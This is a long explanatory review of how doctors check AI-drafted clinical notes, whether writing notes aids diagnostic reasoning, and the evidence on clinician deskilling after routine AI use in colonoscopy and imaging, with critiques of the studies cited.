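Some airport security systems add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tell the screener that it was a test. A hospital could similarly use software to change furosemide 20 mg to 200 mg in one AI-drafted note, then check whether the doctor corrects it. The hospital would then know which errors the doctor should have caught, which it couldn't learn from edit logs alone.

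Suppose a doctor signs 20 AI drafts a day on 220 days a year, and one draft in 100 contains a planted error. She would face 44 of these tests a year. If she caught 22 of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate would run from about 35% to 65%, which is too wide to judge her fairly. A clinic with 50 such doctors would have 2,200 tests a year, enough for a good estimate of the share of planted errors its doctors miss as a group. At a minute each, the tests would take each doctor less than an hour a year.

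A planted error could reach a patient. To prevent this, the software would have to restore the true text as soon as the doctor signed the note, before a pharmacist or the patient could see it. It would also have to show the doctor what it had changed, so that she did not remember a false dose as the real one. A hospital could reduce the risk by planting only harmless errors, but then it would not learn how often its doctors miss dangerous ones.

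The errors also have to look real. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), clinicians had to say whether test cases were real or synthetic. They recognised the synthetic ones in 95 of 110 assessments (86.4%), helped by overly orderly conversations and nonexistent drugs. They also mistook real cases for synthetic ones in more than a third of assessments. Changing one line in a real draft would give fewer clues than inventing a whole case.

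Hospitals could reuse mistakes that scribes have made instead of inventing errors. *One note in three* proposes a study of which of its verified failures clinicians catch when reading at a realistic speed. Such a study could use simulated patients to avoid putting anyone at risk, but it would not show how carefully doctors read at work. Planting errors in live drafts would also be an imperfect measure, because doctors who know about the tests will probably read more closely, though this would benefit patients.

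### The time each check takes

Checking AI drafts takes back some of the time they save, which can be small to begin with. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the scribe saved only half a minute per appointment.

| Design | Time for the clinician | Where people have used or tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance links | Perhaps 10 seconds per claim checked | Inside Epic at NYU Langone; in Abridge's web editor; on invented charts |
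| Judging citations | About 75 to 113 seconds per question, including a first answer | Online study with exam-style questions |
| Traffic lights | A glance, plus time to check what they flag | Custom website with written cases |
| Highlighting | A glance, plus time to check what it marks | Simulated CT reporting |
| Answering first | 57 seconds more per case than seeing the AI first | Online session with written cases |
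| Automated checking | None until it flags a claim | Stanford pilot with real patients, by email |

The 10 seconds for a link is an assumption, and the figures for citations come from the planned length of the whole session. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when Everett and colleagues excluded the physicians who had not followed the procedure.

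NYU Langone's links are part of a working EHR, but Becker's Hospital Review reports no test of whether they help clinicians catch errors. The controlled comparisons of warning lights and of the order of opinions both took place outside the EHR, where physicians had no inbox to clear or next patient waiting. They could therefore give a warning or a disagreement more attention than they might at work.

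If checking each link took 10 seconds, saving half a minute per appointment would give a clinician time to check three of the 40 claims in a note. Checking all 40 would take nearly seven minutes, about as long as those clinicians already spent on their notes.

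## Writing the note as a way of thinking

If checking a draft thoroughly takes about as long as writing the note, a doctor may as well write it herself. Some physicians and educators argue that this would also help her think better, because composing a note is part of working out what is wrong with the patient. In their view, a doctor who edits an AI scribe's draft misses some of that work, even if the scribe made no mistakes.

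### Weed's problem list

According to *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024), Lawrence Weed, then a professor at Yale, came to believe in the 1950s that his residents' haphazard notes were harming the way they thought and learned. He wrote in 1964 that keeping the record should take a student "through the labor of organizing his thoughts". In *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (1968), Weed called for a more organised record and "a more positive attitude about the computer in medicine".

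In Weed's problem-oriented record, the doctor gathers information about the patient, turns it into a list of problems and writes a plan for each one. Notes record, in order, what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination and tests show (objective), what the doctor thinks it means (assessment) and what she will do about it (plan). This format is known as SOAP.

Making the problem list takes judgement. A teaching handout from Loyola University Chicago tells students to define each problem "at its highest level of defensibility", or as specifically as the evidence allows. In Weed's example, a beginner who lists an enlarged heart, swelling, an enlarged liver and breathlessness as four separate problems shows that he doesn't recognise heart failure. A student who writes "heart failure" because of swollen ankles alone is being more specific than the evidence allows.

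*Problem-oriented documentation* reports that 73% of US medical schools taught some form of the problem-oriented medical record by 1973. But Froom (1974) noted in *The Problem Oriented Medical Record* that nobody had proved it improved the quality of care. Medical schools adopted it because the reasoning behind it was persuasive, and much of the current case against AI drafts rests on the same reasoning.

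### What each sentence makes the writer decide

Students still learn to summarise the case, weigh the possible explanations (the differential diagnosis) and justify their plan. The left column of this table contains a complete assessment and plan for an invented patient. BNP is a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

| Sentence in the note | What the writer must decide | What an editor can get away with asking |
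|---|---|---|
| Woman of 68 with high blood pressure and three weeks of worsening breathlessness and leg swelling, which began soon after she started daily ibuprofen. | Which facts from the visit matter | Is this true? |
| Heart failure is most likely, given crackles in both lungs and raised neck veins. | What explains those facts together, and how sure she is | Does this sound right? |
| A clot in the lung is less likely, as both legs are equally swollen and she has no chest pain. | What else could explain them, and what counts against it | Are both legs swollen? Did she deny chest pain? |
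| Stop ibuprofen, start furosemide, and check kidney function and BNP today. | What to do now and what can wait | Are these orders safe? |
| If BNP is normal, look for another cause. | What result would change her mind | Should this line stay in? |

Suppose the patient also mentioned a 14-hour flight the week before her symptoms began, and the AI draft left it out. Long flights raise the risk of a clot. Everything in the draft is still true, and a doctor who edits the draft and checks the third sentence will confirm that both legs are swollen and that the patient has no chest pain. A doctor who writes that sentence herself must search her memory for reasons for and against a clot, and may remember the flight.

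She may also forget it. A careful editor can ask the harder questions in the middle column about any draft, but she can sign the note without asking them. A writer has to think of an alternative diagnosis to finish the third sentence.

### Whether a scribe can safely take the history

As a compromise, Wise suggests that AI may eventually do well at recording the history, medication list and imaging results, but that physicians should perhaps write the assessment and plan themselves, because that is where they reflect on the case. This seems broadly right because most of the decisions in the table come from the assessment and plan, though doctors also do some thinking while they write the supposedly clerical parts.

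For *Documentation as composing*, Bowker, Torti and Goldszmidt (2022) spent more than 110 hours observing 21 medical students and residents at two teaching hospitals in Ontario between June 2018 and August 2019. One first-year resident was copying out a patient's nine medications. After the seventh he stopped, wondered aloud why she was taking one of them, and opened another note to find out. A student writing up her findings realised that she hadn't done a full neurological examination and needed to go back to the patient. If a scribe had filled in those sections, neither trainee would have had the same chance to notice the gap.

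The trainees' reasoning was most visible in the assessment. Another note began with "1) Weakness", and the resident paused there. The patient blamed the weakness on a prescription for the blood thinner Coumadin, but the resident was not convinced. He wrote two queries beside the problem, worked through five more problems in the same way, and went back to the laboratory results to consider ordering more tests.

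Experienced residents wrote much less. One estimated that he wrote out every note in full at the start of his first year, 20–30% by the end of that year, and 1–2% by his third year. He still sometimes wrote down his thinking for complicated patients. This suggests that an AI draft may replace little of an experienced doctor's reasoning in a routine case, but more in a difficult case, where she would otherwise have worked through the problem by writing.

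Bowker and colleagues conclude that writing is essential for junior trainees and advise against scribes for all but the most advanced trainees. This goes further than their evidence, because they watched trainees think while writing but had no comparison group that used scribes. Trainees with scribes might have found other ways to think. Some of the students they observed also filled in every section of the note without trying to make sense of it.

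A drafted history could also affect the diagnosis by steering the doctor who reads it. Clinicians in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* worried that AI summaries would unduly influence their reasoning, although they valued prompts about assessments they had missed. *AI Scribes*, a commentary published in February 2026, cites a study of AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments in which experts judged that about one in six would harm clinical decisions. These judgments do not measure what doctors did after reading the drafts.

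### Essays, brain waves and students' notes

People usually remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. This is some reason to expect that doctors will remember a patient better after writing the note themselves. But remembering a case better may not help a doctor diagnose it, and *The impact of writing on academic performance for medical students* (2021) found little research on whether writing helps medical students learn.

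In studies outside medicine, people report putting less effort into writing when they use AI. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT, and those with it reported less mental effort and attention. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a survey in which office workers described moving from "doing" to "overseeing". These results are unsurprising, since the tool is meant to save effort. For doctors, the important question is whether the effort they save was helping them to reason.

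The best-known study of the question, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity while people wrote essays. The 54 participants, students at universities around Boston, had 20 minutes to answer questions such as "should we always think before we speak?". One group used ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, another used Google without AI answers, and the third used no tools. Each person wrote three essays under the same condition. Over four months, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

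Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity in some frequency bands was lower than that of people who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) list many problems with the study. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for their number. They counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT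 group had more significant connections than the group without tools.

The fourth session is the weakest part of the study. Participants wrote about a topic they had already written about, and no group repeated a topic with the same tool, so practice could explain some of the change. Two passages in the study also give opposite results for quoting. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, and that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think.

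The study is suggestive at best. Its most useful result for medicine may be that people who let ChatGPT write for them couldn't reliably quote the text afterward. A doctor in that position would have trouble if a colleague called to ask what she had meant by a line in her note. But she has also examined the patient, so she has far more to remember than a student who has asked a chatbot about an abstract question.

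*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yale study that comes closer to clinical work. In May 2025, first-year medical students wrote a note about a simulated patient. Forty-seven of them then read a note that Abridge's AI scribe had written from the recording and revised their own. Senior students scored both versions of the students' notes without knowing which was which.

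| Part of the note (score out of 100) | Student's own note | After seeing the AI's note | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 69.1 | 59.6 | 0.05 |
| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 | 0.97 |
| Plan | 81.9 | 76.6 | 0.26 |

The AI's note made no clear difference to the assessment or plan. The chief complaint score probably fell because only 8 of the scribe's 47 chief complaints included how long the symptoms had lasted, and some students copied its brevity. Duration matters because breathlessness that began three hours ago suggests different causes from breathlessness that began three weeks ago.

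Talwalkar and colleagues point out that the students had already done their reasoning before they saw the AI's draft, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had started from it. The oncologists studied by Chen and colleagues also wrote their own replies first but still adopted GPT-4's content, perhaps because they then edited its draft instead of their own text. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that this was the reason.

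### An experiment on writing and editing

None of these studies compares a doctor's diagnostic reasoning after writing a note with her reasoning after editing one. Talwalkar and colleagues call for trials of the two orders, AI first and human first. In such a trial, doctors could see simulated patients under three conditions, in random order: writing the whole note, writing only the assessment and plan beneath an AI-drafted history, and editing a complete AI draft.

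The drafts should be accurate, because an experiment with flawed drafts would mostly measure whether doctors catch errors. A good assessment in the finished note might be entirely the AI's work, so to judge a doctor's reasoning, the researchers would take the note away and ask for her diagnosis, the best alternative and the finding that would change her mind. They would then give her a new result, such as a normal BNP, and see whether she revised her diagnosis. A week later they could ask again about the same patient.

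The trial would need about 290 cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 80% to 70%. About 75 doctors could provide these if each saw four patients per condition, although this rough estimate treats the cases as independent. A second version of the trial should let doctors spend the time they save on talking to the patient, since scribe companies promise this as one of the main benefits.

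### Templates, human scribes and attention to the patient

Many notes took little thought even before AI. Doctors filled in templates, copied yesterday's text and listed examination findings because insurers required them. In January 2021 Medicare reduced the number of these findings that US doctors had to record to justify a bill, according to *Problem-oriented documentation*. Doctors don't lose a chance to reason when software writes text that existed only for billing. Assessments can be mechanical too. A resident may list a patient's fever, low oxygen and high white cell count under three organ systems, each "probably due to pneumonia", without ever listing pneumonia as the diagnosis that explains all three. He may still understand the case well, so the note can be a poor guide to his thinking.

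This objection is a good reason not to defend every line that doctors used to type. It's weaker against the claim about assessments that doctors wrote carefully, which tend to be those for difficult patients.

Human scribes seem to be a stronger counterexample, because doctors have relied on them for years. But a doctor with a human scribe often states her assessment aloud for the scribe to write down, so she still has to decide what it is. Dictation works the same way, and the Ontario residents dictated their admission notes. The important step is deciding on the assessment, whoever types it, and an ambient scribe can also preserve that step if the doctor says what she thinks, as some Irvine clinicians do when they summarise the plan at the end of the visit.

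A doctor doesn't always share her full reasoning with the patient, though. She may explain that the heart is probably struggling but not mention a clot, to avoid frightening the patient over something unlikely. A scribe that works only from the conversation will leave out her reasons for rejecting that diagnosis, or supply its own.

Doctors who no longer type may also reason better, because they can watch the patient. They might notice a wince, or ask a question they would have skipped while typing. *Writing as formation* defends writing as a form of thinking, but accepts that doctors develop bedside judgement mainly through contact with patients, and that a doctor who writes awkwardly may still reason expertly. Better information from the visit could outweigh whatever a doctor loses by not writing it up. *AI Scribes* leaves open whether scribes free clinicians' attention or change how they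 would normally think, and both could be true of the same doctor.

### The doctor writes and the model reviews

Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, prefer to reverse the roles, so that the physician writes the note and an LLM helps to review and improve it. They tested how accurately NotebookLM, a Google tool then running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, transcribed 12 simulated consultations, and found an average of 19 errors per consultation that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. They argue for the reversed roles but did not test them. They fear that doctors who mostly review AI notes will miss errors and gradually lose the ability to challenge the model.

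Having the doctor write first is a form of cognitive forcing. It also limits the damage if the model misses something, because the note is then no worse than it would have been without AI. In the example above, the model could point out that the patient mentioned a long flight and that the assessment calls a clot less likely. This raises a specific question that the doctor can answer in seconds.

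This arrangement also has risks. A model that comments on every note will raise many trivial points, and doctors may learn to dismiss its comments as they dismiss most drug alerts. They may also accept a wrong correction. Unless the model analyses the transcript and chart before it reads the doctor's assessment, it may simply repeat that assessment, as often happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

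A mixed design would keep much of a scribe's convenience. Software could draft the history, leave the assessment and plan blank, and comment once the doctor had filled them in. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* recommends a similar design, in which the scribe prompts physicians to confirm or refine their main conclusions instead of filling them in automatically. Confirming is less demanding than composing, so if the prompt came with a suggested answer, doctors might click to accept it out of habit.

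The 77-word assessment and plan in the example would take a little over half a minute to dictate, not counting thinking time. Dictating it would use up the half-minute per appointment that the scribe saved in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*. A clinic that bought a scribe so that its doctors could see more patients might therefore be unwilling to have the scribe leave that part of the note blank.

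## Skill loss after routine AI use in endoscopy and imaging

To find out whether clinicians lose a skill once software does part of the work, researchers have to measure their unaided performance before and after. This is hard for the reasoning behind a visit note but easier for colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

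Polyp-detection AI analyses live video from the camera and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. These systems recognise images and do not produce text.

### Four endoscopy centres in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an Olympus AI detection system in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial of AI for cancer screening. The equipment automatically switched the system on or off depending on the date, so endoscopists kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

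The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give staff time to get used to AI. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

| Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
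|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). A commentary in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

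The fall in detection may have been mostly in less dangerous growths. Endoscopists found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight afterwards, too few to show whether they missed more.

### Other explanations for the fall

Patients were not randomised to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, calls this a major concern. She adds that it is unclear whether the trial had randomised all the later patients examined without AI.

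Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But the later patients were younger (median age 59, versus 62 in the earlier group), and age affects detection more than sex does. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it did not account for age differences within either group.

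Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Patients who had waited longer may have had different conditions, but this is hard to check because the researchers did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. A heavier workload could have made endoscopists less careful, although their total workload may not have grown much because screening had stopped.

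The detection rate with AI is another reason to suspect that the patients changed. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients and the endoscopists' skills had stayed the same, AI should have raised the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with AI was 25.3%. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain why the later rates were low both with and without AI. Less thorough examinations throughout the later period would also explain this, since AI can only mark polyps that the camera shows.

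The fall was also very uneven across the centres.

| Centre | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI arrived | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Centres 1 and 3 had the highest initial rates and the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the better centres had more to lose, but accept that regression to the mean could explain the larger declines. A centre whose rate is unusually high in autumn by chance will probably have a lower rate in winter, with or without AI.

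The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4%, so five people account for roughly two-thirds of the fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. With so few endoscopists, an unusual autumn for two or three of them, or a change in their patients, could greatly affect the overall rate.

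The number of earlier patients is also odd. Four clinics each contributed almost exactly 200, although the study was meant to include every eligible diagnostic colonoscopy. If the clinics stopped at a quota, how they filled it could affect the results.

AI may still have contributed to the fall despite these problems, and detection dropped at all four centres. In their reply to published letters, the researchers call the study hypothesis-generating and say the field needs better studies to determine whether the effect is real. That description is fair, and more cautious than much of the commentary on the study.

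### Lost ability or less effort

If the fall was real and AI caused it, the endoscopists may have become less able to spot adenomas, or they may have kept that ability but looked less carefully on days without AI. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way, but the hospital would need a different remedy for each problem.

Lower effort seems a more likely explanation than lost ability. The 734 colonoscopies with AI average about 39 per endoscopist. The analysis left out others, but it is hard to believe that people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies lost the ability to recognize adenomas so quickly. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced endoscopists' skills are unlikely to change much over a few months. They use this to play down the effect of time, but it also counts against a rapid loss of ability. Their explanation is that reliance on AI makes clinicians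 "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which mostly describes effort.

In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI, which suggests how the habit could form. In one of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that endoscopists with AI wait for its marks instead of searching for polyps. Someone used to waiting might search too little when no marks appeared. The experiment did not test this, because it measured gaze only in people who were using AI or had never come to depend on it.

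Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, offer a more hopeful explanation that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the folds of the bowel and to decide which growths matter. The Polish study does not support their claim that this is already happening, because the researchers measured a fall in detection but no improvement in anything else. The researchers did not even have data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope.

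Better data could separate effort from ability.

| What researchers could measure | Expected result if effort fell | Expected result if ability fell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on the first unaided days after AI arrives | A drop almost at once | A gradual decline as AI use adds up |
| Withdrawal time and eye movements | Shorter inspection or a narrower gaze | Normal inspection, but the doctor looks at polyps and doesn't recognise them |
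| Scores on video clips when doctors know they are taking a test | As good as before | Worse than before |
| Detection after a centre removes AI for good | Quick recovery | Slow recovery, perhaps only after retraining |

Reduced effort can also turn into skill loss. Searching a video systematically is partly a habit, and an endoscopist who stops doing it for several years may be unable to resume it just by trying harder.

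### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial comes closest to testing whether lost skill recovers. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius system, and then without it again. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

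The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI, and the apparent gain among the less experienced endoscopists almost disappeared after the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists.

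This is reassuring about lasting loss, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no clear difference to their detection while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, which could be the first that a less careful endoscopist misses.

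The timing also differed, as Polish endoscopists switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once AI is removed, which would fit with lower effort. They could look for such a temporary loss in their own data by checking whether detection dipped in the first 20 or so procedures after the removal.

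A three-year Japanese study had a setup closer to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI kept improving in the rooms without it, and those with lower rates showed no significant change.

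As Pedersen and colleagues note, the endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over the three years. The study had no group that had never used AI, so it could not have detected a loss if the endoscopists would have improved even more without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but Budzyń and colleagues did not report that and studied only experienced endoscopists.

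Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the Japanese data found more invasive cancers and more large adenomas without AI than with it. They suspect that the boxes AI draws on the screen draw attention to tiny growths at the expense of serious ones. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, so an endoscopist would hardly need AI to see them, and the team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed. That seems more likely than doctors overlooking growths of that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. Still, the adenoma detection rate is an imperfect measure of skill, because an endoscopist can raise it by finding many small adenomas while missing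 one that proves fatal.

Training with AI may even improve some doctors' unaided work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies of each of six young endoscopists in Kraków, three of whom had trained with the Olympus AI system. Those three found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easily missed, and inspected the bowel for about a minute longer. They may have learned to look slowly because of frequent alerts during training. However, the statistical tests treated the 6,000 patients as independent even though there were only three endoscopists in each group, so one or two naturally careful people could explain the difference.

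### Whether AI's benefit in earlier trials was too large

Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. According to Zhou, a pooled analysis of 44 trials put the adenoma detection rate at 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues think the trials may overstate this gain. If the same endoscopists do both kinds of examination, getting used to AI could make them worse without it, and the trial would then compare AI with care that is worse than usual.

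In their data, a trial run only in the later period would have shown a rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, an apparent gain of 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% that endoscopists achieved before AI was introduced. Both differences could be due to chance, and the second comparison is also valid only if the mix of patients stayed the same.

In their reply to the letters, the researchers note that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI. A three-month test at Zhou's institution found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the system. Weakened comparison groups would explain why AI appears to help more in randomised trials than in routine practice. But endoscopists may also pay more attention to the AI's marks during a trial than on an ordinary day, which would produce the same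 pattern.

Zhou argues that one would have to check, trial by trial, whether the endoscopists in the unaided group had used AI. Researchers could also use data they already have to check how the unaided rate changed during each trial. Endoscopists have had little exposure to AI in the first weeks, so if exposure weakens their skills, the unaided rate should start near its old level and then fall, and AI's apparent benefit should grow.

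Randomising whole clinics avoids much of the problem, because doctors at the clinics without AI never have to use it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of newer detection methods, describes a large study that randomised groups in this way and still found a benefit from AI. Weakened comparison groups could therefore explain some of AI's advantage but are unlikely to explain all of it.

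### Radiologists and other image readers

Imaging would allow a cleaner test than colonoscopy. A radiologist could read a set of old mammograms with known outcomes before her hospital introduced AI and a similar set a year later, both times without AI. A change in patients could not then explain a fall in her score. Radiologists at a hospital without AI could read the same two sets to show how much scores change without AI use.

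*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on skill retention after AI exposure. The mammography and pathology experiments with wrong advice tested how readers behave only while they have an aid. The pathology experts estimated tumour cells alone and then with a model. A third session without the model would have shown whether working with it had changed their own judgement for better or worse.

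Some imaging evidence concerns reduced effort. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support. This effect could appear on the first day of AI use, before anyone had lost any skill. In its position statement *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, the British Society of Echocardiography, which represents specialists in heart ultrasound, similarly warns that errors become more likely when operators do not have to stay actively involved in the analysis. It calls this "operator's dropout".

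An imaging aid might also improve a reader's own skill. If it marks a small tumour that she overlooked, she can see at once what she missed. She will learn more if she reads the image first, because otherwise she can't know whether she would have found the tumour herself. She also needs to find out later whether the mark was right, or she may start making the aid's mistakes.

### From polyps to AI drafts and chatbots

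The reasons for expecting skill loss also apply to LLMs. *Ontological deskilling*, which reviews accounts of skill loss among physicians, describes how doctors practise less, hand mental work over to a tool, and shift from doing a task to supervising it. A doctor who edits LLM drafts gets less practice at composing assessments. She may also think less about other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the screen, much as an endoscopist may search the bowel less while waiting for the AI to mark a suspected polyp.

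An AI scribe could take away more practice than a polyp detector does. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove, while a doctor with a scribe may stop writing notes altogether. Skill loss could therefore be greater for writing, even if the fall in detection in the Polish study turns out to have another cause.

Several differences make the size of any loss hard to predict from colonoscopy:

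- Polyp detection is a rapid visual search. The camera moves on, and an endoscopist who looks away for a few seconds may never see the polyp. A doctor thinking about a diagnosis can stop, reread the chart or ring a colleague.
- The box appears at once, beside the polyp. An LLM's draft arrives after the consultation, when the doctor has already spoken to the patient and probably formed an opinion.
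- Doctors practise diagnosis in many other places. They explain their reasoning to patients, present cases to colleagues and treat people whose records no AI has touched. Endoscopists have few other chances to practise finding polyps.
- An LLM can give reasons, so a doctor may learn something from it that she can use later without it. A box shows only where to look.

The Polish endoscopists went back to working without AI every few days, so a drop in their unaided performance showed up within months. A doctor who always uses an AI scribe might not notice any loss of skill until the scribe fails or she moves to a clinic without one.

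The Polish study is a good reason to test clinicians who use LLMs, but it doesn't show how many diagnoses they will miss. To find out, researchers could have doctors diagnose two equally difficult sets of written cases unaided, one before their clinic introduces an LLM and one a year later. Doctors at clinics without the tool would do the same. Some cases should require a rare diagnosis or an awkward follow-up question, because doctors probably get enough practice diagnosing common illnesses to stay good at it whatever software they use.

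### Practising without the tool

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend deliberate practice with AI switched off, during routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and interfaces to show how uncertain the AI is and what it based its marks on. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose regular sessions without AI for doctors in specialist training, along with formal tests of competence. Neither letter presents a trial of these proposals.

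The colonoscopy studies provide some evidence on whether sessions without AI would help doctors maintain their unaided performance. At the Polish centres, 47% of the later colonoscopies in the study took place without AI, yet detection fell in those procedures. At the Japanese hospital, where half of the rooms had no AI, unaided detection did not decline. Time away from the tool therefore does not by itself guarantee that doctors keep performing well. If the main problem is effort, they may need to know that somebody is measuring their unaided results.

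A hospital would need more than 800 unaided colonoscopies by the same endoscopist from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in her results. At five a week, that would take over three years per period. The hospital could pool its endoscopists' results to find a general decline, but to help an individual it would need a quicker measure, such as a test with recorded videos or a review of how long she spends inspecting the bowel.

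Switching AI off may also harm patients. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, a hospital that did 100 colonoscopies without it would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients than it would have with AI. Simulation avoids this risk, but endoscopists know they are practising and will probably try harder than they do at the end of a long list of procedures.

Another option is to keep AI on but make the doctor act first. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors suggest that cognitive forcing might help restore critical thinking. For example, a detection system could wait two seconds before drawing a box, giving the endoscopist a chance to spot the polyp herself. She would get some practice with every patient and still have the tool's help, but the box would have to appear before the camera moved on.

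### Skills that doctors may no longer need

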